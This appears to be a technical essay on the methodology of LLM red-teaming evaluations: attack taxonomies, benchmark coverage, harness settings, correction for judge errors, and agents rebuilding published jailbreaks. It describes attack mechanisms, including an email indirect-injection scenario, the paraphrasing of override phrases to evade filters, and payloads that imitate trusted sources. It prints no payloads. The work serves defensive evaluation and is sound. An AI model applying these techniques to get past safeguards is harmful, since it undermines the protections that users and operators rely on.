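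Iyer and colleagues measured agreement on a larger taxonomy of their own. Two annotators labelled the same 115 attacks and chose the same broad cell for 86.1% of them. For individual leaves, their Cohen's kappa was 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This taxonomy has hundreds of leaves and different rules, so these figures don't measure how well the MLCommons rules work. But they suggest that a team shouldn't draw strong conclusions from a category that contains only one or two attacks, because a different annotator might have left it empty.

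The MLCommons tree does not cover the email attacks because it excludes indirect prompt injection. It also excludes multi-turn conversations. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) presents another mechanism-based taxonomy, along with an Italian dataset that includes both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. Anyone comparing results across the two taxonomies would first have to work out which labels correspond. The email team can borrow the placement rules but has to write its own categories.

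### An audit of existing benchmarks

A taxonomy can also show which attacks nobody is testing. Iyer and colleagues collected 932 papers from Promptfoo's database, dating from 2023 to the first half of 2026, and used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks. After merging duplicate names, they had 2,521 groups of attacks, which they sorted into a taxonomy with 507 leaves. Of these leaves, 401 contain at least one attack from the papers. They added the other 106 from the wider security literature and their own reasoning about possible threats.

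Iyer and colleagues then arranged the leaves in a matrix based on STRIDE, a checklist that software engineers use to identify possible threats. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). They used four of these as rows and left out spoofing and repudiation, which they consider inapplicable to attacks on a deployed model. They treat bypassing a model's safety training as tampering, and hijacking its tools as elevation of privilege. They class an email's imitation of a trusted source as a technique, even though it resembles spoofing, because the rows contain only the attacker's targets.

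Each of the six columns represents a defence that an attack gets around. Instructional attacks defeat the model's ranking of whose instructions to follow, persuasion defeats its safety training, and obfuscation defeats input filters. Cross-modal attacks use images or sound to avoid safeguards designed for text. Indirect injection crosses the boundary between trusted instructions and outside data, and the last column is for attacks on the model's internal workings. HERON's target is tool hijacking, because the attacker wants the assistant to take an action, and its column is indirect injection, because the attack arrives in an email. If the attacker had only wanted harmful text, the target would have been safety bypass.

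The table gives the number of leaves in each cell and shows which cells each of three benchmarks tests. H stands for HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark with 18 attack methods. I stands for InjecAgent and A for AgentDojo, which both test agents against indirect injection.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
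| Safety bypass | 78 (H, partial) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partial) | 0 | 13 |
| Tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Information theft | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The benchmarks test 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. Iyer and colleagues counted a cell as fully covered if a benchmark had at least five methods or a dedicated set of tests for it, and as partially covered if a benchmark had one to four methods. Without the two partially covered cells, coverage falls to 4 of 24, or about 17%. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test the same two cells, and HarmBench shares none with either, although Iyer and colleagues say that the three benchmarks have no cells in common.

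Counting leaves gives a very different figure. The six covered cells contain most of the taxonomy:

$$\frac{78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0}{507} = \frac{409}{507} \approx 81\%.$$

This calculation counts every leaf in a covered cell, whether or not a benchmark tests it. HarmBench's four cells contain 364 leaves, far more than its 18 methods could test. The 25% figure ignores the number of leaves, so a cell with one leaf counts as much as a cell with 125. Iyer and colleagues still prefer it because the number of leaves partly reflects what researchers have chosen to study. Neither figure measures how many payloads a benchmark has in a cell or how strong they are.

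One of the covered cells, information theft by indirect injection, contains no leaves. Iyer and colleagues describe it as a gap in the literature, even though two of the benchmarks they audited test for it. The inconsistency probably arose because they placed most attacks by looking up the corresponding leaf, but placed the agent benchmarks directly by mechanism and goal. Even one team using a single matrix can therefore get inconsistent results if it follows two placement procedures.

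The audit covers only public benchmarks, so companies may have private tests for some of the empty cells. Iyer and colleagues checked three more jailbreak benchmarks, including JailbreakBench, and these added no new cells. Their collection of papers included only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey, although other papers in the collection had mentioned the techniques from the 18 missing ones. I wouldn't treat 100% coverage as the goal for any single benchmark, since many attacks on a model's internals require access that an outside tester of a commercial product doesn't have. But no benchmark in the audit tests service disruption at all, and published attacks of that kind have made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens.

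### Writing a coverage statement

A coverage statement should list the cells a team tested, the number of instances in each, and the cells it left empty. The email team could start with: "We tested one of the 24 cells, tool hijacking by indirect injection. Our threat model excludes the other 23." This is honest but doesn't show which tricks the writers tried, so the team can add a breakdown by mechanism (the numbers here are again illustrative).

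| Mechanism | Emails | Mailboxes that received at least one |
|---|---|---|
| MAIL-01: presents the instruction as part of the user's task | 455 | 81 |
| MAIL-02: imitates a trusted source | 312 | 58 |
| MAIL-03: disguises the text of the instruction | 205 | 44 |
| MAIL-04: divides the instruction between subject and body | 0 | 0 |
| No dominant mechanism | 28 | 17 |

The number of mailboxes matters because sending 312 emails to three mailboxes would be a much narrower test than sending them to 58. The last row lists the mixed attacks. Without it, readers wouldn't know what had happened to 28 of the thousand emails, and might suspect that the team had removed them because those attacks succeeded.

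A zero also needs an explanation, because a second team that wants to extend the test would respond differently depending on the reason for it. MAIL-04 was in scope, since the threat model allows the attacker to write both the subject and the body, but the writers didn't try it. In other cases, a team may have run the attacks but been unable to score them. For example, Maple and colleagues' benchmark includes an attack for each of the eight MLCommons categories but reports no result for content framing and deception because of a problem with the judge. Other teams might leave a cell empty because they know of no attack that fits it.

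A coverage statement should also make clear whether it refers to categories or leaves. Maple and colleagues covered all eight categories, but they implemented only 12 attacks, each belonging to one leaf, so they covered at most 12 of the 17 leaves. They keep the attacks' identities private, so readers can't tell which leaves are empty. A team with less sensitive attacks could publish a list of the leaves it covered without revealing any payloads.

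### Equal coverage with unequal attacks

Two teams can report the same cells and the same number of instances but run tests of very different difficulty. Most jailbreak methods have settings that can determine whether the attack works. For their benchmark, Maple and colleagues tried each method with various documented settings on about 15 requests and three models, then kept the settings with the highest success rates. If another team ran the same methods with default settings, its catalogue would have identical labels, but its attacks would probably be weaker.

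Maiorano's experiment shows how much an attack's wording can matter. He tested a filter that blocks prompts containing certain well-known phrases, such as requests to ignore previous instructions. When he had a language model paraphrase 60 attack templates in five ways each, the share of attacks blocked fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 points for attempts to extract the system prompt. His categories come from a list of ten risks to LLM applications published by OWASP, a software security organisation. These categories describe outcomes, so the reworded attacks kept the same labels. A taxonomy based on mechanisms might have put some of them in a separate leaf for paraphrases, which would have shown readers part of the difference.

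It wouldn't have shown all of it, because paraphrases also vary in quality. Broad leaves make the problem worse. In Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, 60 leaves each contain ten or more techniques, and one leaf for altered images contains 126. A team could use the weakest of the 126 and report the same coverage as a team that used the strongest. Splitting the leaf would only partly help, because even a single technique can have strong and weak instances. MLCommons (2026) found it essential to generate several variants of each attack and to document how it chose among them. Readers can then at least see whether a team picked its variants at random or kept the most successful ones.

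Teams can partly solve this by measuring the strength of their attacks in each category on a public reference model. Suppose one team's MAIL-02 emails succeed 30% of the time against its own assistant, and another team's succeed 12% of the time against a different assistant. Both teams then send their emails to the same open-weight model, with the same system prompt, tools and settings. If the success rates on that model are 50% and 20%, the first team probably wrote stronger emails, and the two assistants may be about equally resistant. If both rates are 35%, the original gap is more likely to come from the assistants or the harnesses. Each team can run this test privately and publish only the success rate for each category.

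The reference model needs to be hard enough to attack that it separates strong attacks from weak ones. On an old model with few safeguards, both sets of emails might succeed 95% of the time, and the comparison wouldn't show which set was stronger. The teams also shouldn't develop their attacks on the reference model, or its results will overstate how strong those attacks are on other models. For a similar reason, Maple and colleagues barred any model used to create attacks from also being a target in their benchmark, but after running it they discovered that one model had been used for both.

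Testing attacks on a single reference model can still rank them in the wrong order for a different target. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a conference presentation, compares attacks that generate many independent variants with attacks that revise each attempt in response to the target's answers. The revising attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4 (71.5% versus 45.0%) but less often against GPT-5.1 (26.8% versus 50.9%). A team that used GPT-4 as its reference would therefore have ranked the two kinds of attack incorrectly for GPT-5.1. Using several reference models from different developers would make such a mistake easier to notice.

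0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes a score that builds in this kind of breadth. A bug bounty programme, which pays people to report flaws, uses it to rate jailbreaks:

$$\text{Score} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD).$$

$BV$ is the share of tested vendors whose models the attack affects, and $BM$ is the share of tested models it affects. $RT$ is the share of tested subjects for which the attack works, and $FD$ is the average fidelity of the outputs when it succeeds. An attack that affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and half the subjects, with an average fidelity of 0.8, scores 6.45 out of 10. A catalogue could print this score without revealing the payload. But the formula doesn't include how often the attack succeeds or how many attempts it needs, so a team would still have to publish success rates for a stated number of attempts.

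## Specifying the harness, the scoring and the results record

Two teams can use the same threat model, write equally strong attacks and still report different success rates because their software behaves differently. One harness might resend an email whenever the assistant refuses, while the other goes to the next test. One judge might count any use of the log as a success, while the other requires the word HERON. Few of these details would help an attacker, so a team that withholds its payloads can usually still publish most of its harness settings and scoring rules.

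### What a comparable harness has to fix

The table below gives harness settings for the email test, with illustrative values. The attacker's budget and feedback rule stay in the threat model.

| Setting | Email test |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider's dated name for the exact version, the means of access and the dates of the runs. For an open-weight model, the exact revision of the weights, the precision at which the team stored them and the software that ran them. |
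| System prompt | The full text. If the text is sensitive, its length, its purpose and a description of each rule about untrusted content. |
| Tools and permissions | The assistant can list mail, open mail and write up to 200 characters to a log without asking the user. It has no internet access. |
| Decoding | Temperature 0.7 and one response per call, with all other sampling settings listed. |
| Retries | Up to three after a network failure. None after a refusal or a badly formed tool call. |
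| Limits | 25 model calls per run, 1,000 tokens of output per call and 32,000 tokens of input. The harness reports an error if the input is too long, and never shortens it. |
| Order of operations | Reset the mailbox and log, deliver the mail, run the filter, send the user's request, wait for the assistant to finish, copy the log, run the judge. |
| Refusals and errors | A refusal by the assistant is a failed attack. A network failure or time-out is neither a success nor a failure, and the team reports how many occurred. |
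| Matched runs | Every mailbox also runs once without the extra email and once with the sanitised example. |

Retries can give the attacker unreported attempts. Suppose each email has a 5% chance of success per attempt, and the harness resends it up to three times if the assistant refuses. If every failure is a refusal and the attempts are independent, the chance of success per email rises to 18.5%, although the report still lists only one attempt.

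Runs that end in errors can change the denominator of an attack success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful text often led to account suspensions, which would have interrupted runs and biased the sample. A team that loses runs this way should report how many it lost. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, lists the number of runs in each outcome category, so readers can calculate the success rate with or without particular categories. In one pairing of harness and model, attacks succeeded in 212 of 328 runs, which is 64.6% of all runs, or 70.7% after excluding 28 runs in two of the other categories.

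The matched runs check one of the catalogue's preconditions, that the assistant can open its mail and do its ordinary job.

### How much the settings matter

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Shadows*, examined 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine pitfalls:

- *data poisoning*: training on internet data without checking it for planted material
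- *label inaccuracy*: relying on a model's labels without checking them
- *data leakage*: letting test items into the training data
- *model collapse*: degrading a model by training it on other models' output
- *spurious correlations*: rewarding a model for learning irrelevant patterns
- *context truncation*: cutting off input that is too long for the model
- *prompt sensitivity*: ignoring the effect of small changes in wording
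- *surrogate fallacy*: assuming that findings about one model apply to others
- *model ambiguity*: failing to identify the exact model

Every paper had at least one pitfall. Model ambiguity was the most common, affecting 53 papers fully and another nine partly, and none of them discussed it.

To see whether this matters, the researchers repeated a published method for detecting hate speech with two dated versions of GPT-4. The original paper named its model only as "GPT-4", so someone reproducing the work could have used either version. One version was 88.7% accurate and found 82% of the hateful tweets, while the other was 77.2% accurate and found only 41%. Evertz and colleagues round the accuracy gap to 12% in their conference slides.

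Attack success rates can vary as much. In another experiment, the model had a secret key in its system prompt, and the researchers tried about 1,000 times to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. The success rate was 4.6% on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another. They also tested *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. For 8-bit copies of CodeLlama, an open-weight model, the rate was 14% with one supplier's copy and 63% with another's. Unquantized copies from the same suppliers gave 18% and 19%. The experiment shows that the model's name and the number of bits aren't enough to identify the target, though it doesn't show which difference between the 8-bit packages was responsible.

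Formatting also affects attack success. *AdversariaLLM* reports that correcting tokenization and related formatting raised it by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack algorithm. The paper also warns about *chat templates*, the text that software puts around each message before the model processes it. Some templates insert the current date, so the same test can send different input on a different day. The paper's toolbox stores the full token sequence to make such changes visible. A team with private payloads can't publish that sequence, but it can publish the template and fix the date.

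Papers often omit these details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored twelve papers on five kinds of disclosure and found a mean of 0.38 out of 1. No paper reported cost or fully specified its harness. The main gap was that papers identified software environments by tags, which a maintainer can later move to different software. This was a small pilot with a new scoring system, so the exact mean matters less than the recurring gaps.

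Publishing the code helps only if other people can run it. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39% had code that ran without modification. Some repositories didn't specify which version of OpenAI's Python library they needed, and stopped working when version 1.0 changed how programs call it. If two teams repair the same code differently, they may run different tests. To avoid this, a reproduction report for *AgentS4D* should give the versions of the test cases, software container, harness, adapter, analysis code and results archive.

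### Broken harnesses with believable results

A harness can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited an indirect prompt injection benchmark and found four defects.

The most basic problem was that most payloads never reached the agent. The harness inserted a payload only if a text field matched one of four fixed strings, and it gave no warning when none matched. It failed to insert 39 of the 43 payloads but still counted all 43 scenarios as attacks. In the affected scenarios, the agent faced the default contents of a shared test environment, so the benchmark was mostly repeating one crude attack.

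The judge was faulty too. It counted an attack as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of what the agent did with it. In the email test, any log entry would count as a success, so an assistant whose normal job included logging the number of messages it had read would fail every time. Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when the judge checked only the tool's name and 1.2%, or three runs, when it also checked the arguments.

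The benchmark was also meant to measure how often defences blocked legitimate work, but it counted missing files and models' inability to use tools as blocked work. For example, it reported a high rate of false rejections for an agent with no defence, which is impossible because there was nothing to reject the work. Finally, the benchmark saved only overall percentages and not individual runs, so nobody could have found the other defects from its results.

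The audited benchmark had reported a 62.8% attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. In Shaw's corrected harness, none of the 43 attacks succeeded, although the agent read the injected text in 41 of them. This is good evidence that the old figure was wrong, but weak evidence that the model is secure. Zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 8%, and nobody adapted the attacks to the target. The audit also covers just one benchmark, so it can't show how common these defects are. Shaw is withholding the full attack suites and per-scenario results until the paper's final version appears, so outsiders can't yet recalculate the rates.

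Shaw's replacement harness runs *feasibility checks* before each test. It rejects a set of scenarios if:

- a payload's specified location doesn't exist in the test environment
- the attacker's goal requires a tool or database column that doesn't exist
- the payload is somewhere the agent has no reason to look during the user's task
- the environment lacks something the agent needs for the user's task

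The email team could check that the extra message is in the mailbox, that the log accepts the word HERON, that the summary requires the assistant to open the message, and that the assistant can write a summary when there is no attack. It could publish these checks and the number of scenarios that passed without revealing any emails. Shaw also gave each model ten trivial tasks that required tools. One model failed all ten, so Shaw classed its security as unmeasurable.

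### Scoring when outsiders can't read the transcripts

The email test's judge is code that anyone can inspect, but most jailbreak tests use a person or a model as the judge. If the transcripts are private, outsiders can't check such a judge's verdicts directly. They can still assess its reliability if the team publishes the rubric, the judge's exact version and its error rates against human labels.

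The rubric matters because researchers define a harmful answer differently. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) rated responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't have worked. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained open-weight models to give convincing but wrong answers to hazardous requests if someone removes their refusals. A classifier that looked for compliance counted nearly all these answers as successful attacks. For the seven models that passed the study's tests, a judge that checked whether the procedures would work found fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of each model's answers. An attack success rate of nearly 100% could therefore be correct as a measure of compliance but badly misleading as a measure of whether the answers would work.

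*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording a judge model's revision, prompt, decoding settings and the order in which it receives material. The record should also cover the program that extracts an answer from the text and the rules for excluding runs, because a change to either can alter the score even if the text stays the same. *AdversariaLLM*'s companion package, JudgeZoo, provides 13 judges and warns users when their settings differ from those in earlier work.

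A judge that agrees well with people on ordinary responses may not do so on responses produced under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected more than 6,400 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under five attack methods. On average, the four established judges it tested did only slightly better than chance. This probably overstates their errors in everyday use, because the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful, then balanced harmful and harmless examples for the comparison. That excludes the many plain refusals that are easy to judge. The labels also can't be used to measure how often that first judge missed a harmful response.

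A single agreement figure can hide a lopsided pattern of errors. In Russinovich's study, an expert who couldn't see the judge's verdicts reviewed 140 answers and couldn't decide on 39. The expert agreed with the judge on 72% of the rest. The expert found a fatal flaw in 42 of the 49 answers that the judge had marked as having one, and in 21 of the 52 that it had marked as having none. Adjusting for these errors roughly halved the estimated effect of the defence. A team can publish all these counts without releasing any of the answers.

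Judge models can also refuse to score answers. When Russinovich tried a second OpenAI model as a judge on 220 answers, content filters blocked about 16% of them. Two attempts with Claude models produced verdicts on only 64% and 42%. The unjudged answers tended to be the most harmful, so a jailbreak team that counted the judge's refusals as failed attacks would make its system look safer than it is.

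### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. In 10,000 attempts, the attack will succeed 500 times, and the judge will catch 450 of those successes. It will also flag 475 of the 9,500 failures. The team will report 925 successes, a rate of 9.25%, and more than half of them will be mistakes.

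Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. Let $\theta$ be the true success rate and $p$ the rate the judge reports. The judge's *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of real successes it catches, and its *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of failures it correctly recognises. On average,

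$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.0925 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.0425}{0.85} = 0.05.$$

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. Here the precision is 450/925, or about 49%, and the corrected rate is 4.5%. This removes the false alarms but leaves out the 50 successes the judge missed. Precision also depends on how often the attack works. If the true rate were 50%, the same judge would have a precision of about 95%, so a team can't measure precision on one system and apply it to another with a very different success rate.

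The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, which adds uncertainty. Suppose it tests 2,000 responses and the judge flags 185. On a separate set labelled by people, the judge correctly classifies 180 of 200 successes and 190 of 200 failures. The corrected rate is again 5%, but the 95% confidence interval, using the formula Lee and colleagues recommend, is roughly 0.6% to 8.3%. Most of that width comes from having only 200 labelled failures. Labelling more failures would help more than labelling more successes, because almost all the test responses are failures, so even a small error in the false-alarm rate matters.

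The correction cannot be used if the judge is no better than chance, because the denominator is then zero and the judge's verdicts contain no information about the true rate. If the reported rate is lower than the judge's estimated false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative rate. This can happen by chance, but it may also mean that the judge makes different errors on the test responses than on the labelled ones.

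*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models without justification. Suppose a second system also has a true attack success rate of 5%, but its writing style makes the judge wrongly count 10% of failed attacks as successes. The measured rate will be 14%. Correcting this with the first system's error rates gives 10.6%, so the second system will look about twice as vulnerable as the first, even though the two are equally vulnerable. The team should report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with confidence intervals, and state whether the published success rates are raw or corrected.

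False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, a team that makes ten attempts per task and counts the task as broken after one flag would report a success rate of about 40% against a system that resisted every attempt. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N, an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, benefited especially from such errors. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. A person could then check some of them before the team counts the request as a success.

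### A results record without the text

*Fool's Gold* shows how a team can release results while withholding harmful text. Its artifact policy provides for releasing numeric verdicts, counts, scores and confidence intervals, so that readers can recalculate the reported statistics. It also provides for releasing the training and attack harness, the evaluation programs, the judge's structure and each model's settings. It withholds the generated procedures, altered models, corpus of wrong answers and non-public attack details. Only vetted researchers can get the full rubric and worked examples.

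Russinovich acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the exact training runs or the judgements about the content of the answers from public code alone, because both require restricted material. They can check the arithmetic, but they can't read an answer to decide whether the judge was wrong. The location of the public files is also undecided, so the release is still only planned and nobody has tested it.

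The email team could publish one row like the following for each run. The values are illustrative.

| Field | Example | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | R-00417 | Refer to a particular run when asking the team about it |
| Catalogue entry and payload identifier | MAIL-02, P-183 | Calculate success rates by mechanism and see how often the team reused an email |
| Seed and mailbox identifiers | S-01, M-058 | Count successes by task |
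| Condition and attempt | Attack, 4 of 10 | Compare attacked and unattacked runs, and plot success against budget |
| Settings identifier | H-1.2 | Find the public file of harness settings |
| Run status | Completed | Include or exclude refusals, errors and time-outs |
| Observed events | Email opened: yes. Log used: yes. Entry was HERON only: no. | Apply a looser or stricter definition of success |
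| Verdict and judge score | Failure, 0 | Recalculate the success rate or, for a judge with graded scores, change the threshold |
| Human verdict | Failure | Estimate the judge's error rates |
| Cost | 6 calls, 9,400 tokens, 21 seconds | Compare results at equal cost |

The results record should store observed events in a separate field from the verdict. If the benchmark that Shaw audited had published only a verdict for each run, readers couldn't have discovered that its judge ignored the arguments. With separate entries for "log used" and "entry was HERON only", they could calculate the success rate both with and without checking the arguments, and notice the gap.

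The results record shouldn't contain free text, because an error message can include part of a payload and a judge's written explanation can quote a harmful answer. The team can replace these with fixed codes, such as "time-out" or "refusal". The team should also use arbitrary payload identifiers, because a descriptive file name could reveal how the attack works.

The settings file needs the values the program actually used, including defaults. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for evaluations with model judges, saves these along with the exact command, the software versions and the number of items. If a later version of the program changes a default, readers will still know the original value. If the item count doesn't match the number of result rows, readers can tell that a run stopped early or that someone filtered the data. The email team would have to remove any private text from the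 command before publishing it.

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common format that stores overall results in one file and prompts, outputs and individual scores in an optional second file. A team with private transcripts could publish the first file and the second with its text removed. Readers would still have to trust that each row matches a real transcript, although cryptographic digests and signed logs can make later tampering easier to detect.

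### Calibrating two harnesses on public attacks

Before two teams compare private results, they should check that their harnesses agree on attacks both can see. The original team can publish a *calibration set*, a small collection of well-known attacks with the results they produced on an open-weight model. The second team then runs the same attacks on the same model, so any large difference must come from the harness, the judge or the copy of the model. Running private payloads on a reference model serves a different purpose, which is to measure how strong the payloads are.

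Much of the material already exists. An email test could use the public LLMail-Inject emails. For jailbreaks, a team could use *AdversariaLLM*, which implements 12 attack methods for open-weight models, and the judges in JudgeZoo. *A Coin Flip for Safety* released JudgeStressTest, a set of responses that judges tend to get wrong, and ReliableBench, a set of requests whose responses are easier to judge consistently.

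The second team would start with the runs that contain no attack. It would then run its judge on the original team's saved responses. Any disagreement at this stage must come from the judge, because no model is generating new text. The team would send the public attacks through its own harness only after these two steps.

Suppose the original team ran 50 public emails in each of 20 mailboxes and got a success rate of 30%. With 1,000 independent runs per team, identical setups would usually produce rates within about 4 percentage points of each other. If the second team gets 31%, it can move on to its private attacks, but if it gets 12%, its setup probably has a fault. The two teams can find the fault by comparing individual runs, which they couldn't do if the transcripts were private.

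The set should include some attacks that usually work, some that usually fail and many in between, because uniformly easy attacks would reveal as little here as they do on a weak reference model. It should also use every route the private attacks use, since an email test calibrated only on message bodies could miss a harness that drops the subject line. The original team also has to specify the exact copy of the model, because Evertz and colleagues' two 8-bit copies of CodeLlama differed by far more than 4 points.

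Contamination matters less for a calibration set than for a private benchmark, because training new models on the public attacks won't change the old model's saved weights.

A harness can pass calibration and still fail on a commercial model, which may use a different chat template, format errors differently or apply a filter that the open-weight model lacks. The teams can reduce this risk by sending the same harmless requests to the commercial model and comparing the tool calls, token counts and error codes. They should do this on the same day, in case the provider changes the model between their runs.

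## How closely results have been reproduced from written descriptions

Even when two harnesses produce matching results on public attacks, the second team must write its own private attacks from the threat model and the catalogue. Withholding payloads therefore works only if these documents let an honest team reach a comparable success rate without giving an attacker enough to cause harm. Most of the evidence on how well written descriptions work comes from studies in which AI agents try to reproduce published research, since agents can attempt dozens of papers in the time a person would need for a few.

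### Thirty jailbreaks rebuilt from their papers

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, AI agents wrote programs to carry out jailbreaks described in papers. One agent read each paper, including its appendices, and wrote a plan. Another wrote the program, and a third compared the program with the plan line by line and asked for corrections. The researchers then ran each rebuilt attack under the conditions in its paper, with the same requests, target model and judge where feasible. GPT-4o replaced any original judge that was human or impractical to use.

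The agents rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 with help from the original authors' code and eight from the paper alone. They took an average of 28.2 minutes per attack, with no human programming. For each attack, the researchers subtracted the published success rate from the rebuilt attack's rate. These deviations ranged from −16 to +20 percentage points, with a mean of +0.26. Their average size, ignoring sign, was 5.7 points.

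The mean is close to zero because errors in opposite directions cancel. The table below groups the attacks using the published and rebuilt rates in the paper's results. (On those rates, the mean absolute deviation for all 30 is 5.9 points, because three of the deviations that the paper prints don't match the rates beside them.)

| Group | Attacks | Mean deviation | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
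| Rebuilt with the authors' code | 22 | +2.0 | 6.2 |
| Rebuilt from the paper alone | 8 | −4.5 | 5.2 |
| Published rate above 90% | 15 | −3.2 | 4.3 |
| Published rate of 80–90% | 6 | +0.8 | 4.6 |
| Published rate below 80% | 9 | +5.7 | 9.5 |

Twelve of the 30 rebuilt attacks missed the published rate by more than 5 points, and six missed it by more than 10. Errors of that size can easily make a comparison between two systems misleading, because a rebuilt attack that is weaker than the original makes its target look safer than it is.

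Averages over many attacks are more trustworthy. The 30 deviations have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of about 8.2 points. If the errors are independent, the average for a category of 12 attacks has a standard deviation of only

$$\frac{8.2}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}.$$

But averaging can't remove an error that tends to go in one direction. Six of the eight attacks the agents rebuilt from the paper alone fell short of the published rate. Eight is too few to establish a general bias, but a team working only from text should allow for the possibility that its attacks are somewhat too weak.

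The study may also overstate how easy reproduction is. Half of the original attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and it is hard to tell strong attacks from weak ones on targets that weak. The mean absolute deviation was more than twice as large for attacks with published rates below 80%, which left more room for error in both directions. Seven of the eight attacks in the paper-only group had published rates above 85%, so the group's small errors may not carry over to better-defended systems.

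The researchers also corrected errors in only one direction. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, another agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it. These repairs cut the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. The researchers did not do the same for the four attacks that overshot by more than 10 points. On these figures, the repairs raised the overall mean by about 1.7 points, from roughly −1.5.

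Repairing attacks until they reach the published rate is a reasonable way to build a library of strong attacks, but it would be a poor way to check a disputed result, because a team that does this will tend to agree with the paper even if the paper is wrong.

A program that closely follows the original code can still produce a different success rate. The researchers compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code on eight criteria, such as control flow, prompts and parameters. All four passed, with scores between 12 and 16 out of 16. One scored 13, but its success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher than the original paper reported. It used a fixed temperature where the original varied it, although the study doesn't establish that this caused the gap. All four attacks had public code, so the comparison doesn't directly test the programs that agents wrote from text alone.

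### What the original code adds

For five attacks, the researchers had agents work once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the authors' code. In the second condition, the agents could read the code but didn't run it.

| Source of the attack | Mean success rate on the five attacks |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the paper alone | 66.5% |
| Original papers' own results | 77.0% |
| Rebuilt from the paper and code | 86.3% |

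Access to the code raised the success rate by about 5 points for the two simplest cases and by about 49 points for the most complicated attack. The code mostly supplied details that the papers left out, such as default settings, exact prompt formatting and retry rules. The basic idea of each attack was usually clear from the text.

A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean a closer reproduction, though. On average, the text-only versions scored 10.5 points below the published results, and the versions built with code scored 9.3 points above them. In one case, the agents ended up further from the published 48.0% with the code (64.4%) than with the text alone (54.3%). The researchers attribute the largest overshoot in the full study partly to stronger retries. Like a harness that resends emails after a refusal, stronger retries can mean that the reproduction tests a more persistent attacker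 than the original did.

The researchers chose the five attacks partly because they had shown large gains, so a typical attack may benefit less from its code. The conference slides for *Jailbreak Foundry* describe working from the paper alone as "still viable", citing the eight attacks that had no usable code. This is fair for those eight, but five of the eight don't search for a better prompt, so the agents had less to get wrong. The most complicated of the five attacks in the comparison reached only about half its published success rate without the code.

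The result also depends on which model reads the description. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model that wrote the plans with Kimi-K2.5. For the same complicated attack, this cut the success rate from 100% to 46%, even though the agents still had the paper and the code. Removing the planning step cut it only to 94%, so a bad plan did more harm than no plan. The success rate for a simple attack without public code varied much less, staying between 72% and 84% through five such changes. The researchers tried each variation just once per attack, so the smaller differences may be noise.

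People can also struggle to match published success rates. Maple and colleagues couldn't always do so when they implemented attacks for the MLCommons benchmark from the available documentation. They point out that papers define success differently, that the original tests often used older and more vulnerable models, and that an attack developed against one model may transfer poorly to others. Their difficulties don't show that the descriptions were inadequate, because the target and the judge had changed too. *Jailbreak Foundry* reduces this problem by matching the original conditions.

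### Descriptions without the payloads

*Jailbreak Foundry* measures the effect of withholding code, but it provides little evidence about the effect of also withholding templates and payloads. Neither of its conditions matches the case where a team publishes a catalogue and withholds its payloads. Jailbreak papers often print the templates from which an attacker makes payloads, and the planning agent had instructions to copy these word for word. An agent working "from the paper alone" therefore lacked the program but often had the most important text.

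The study also covers only text jailbreaks that need no access to a model's weights. An indirect injection test such as the HERON emails has more parts to rebuild, including the mailbox, the tools and the way the assistant reads its mail.

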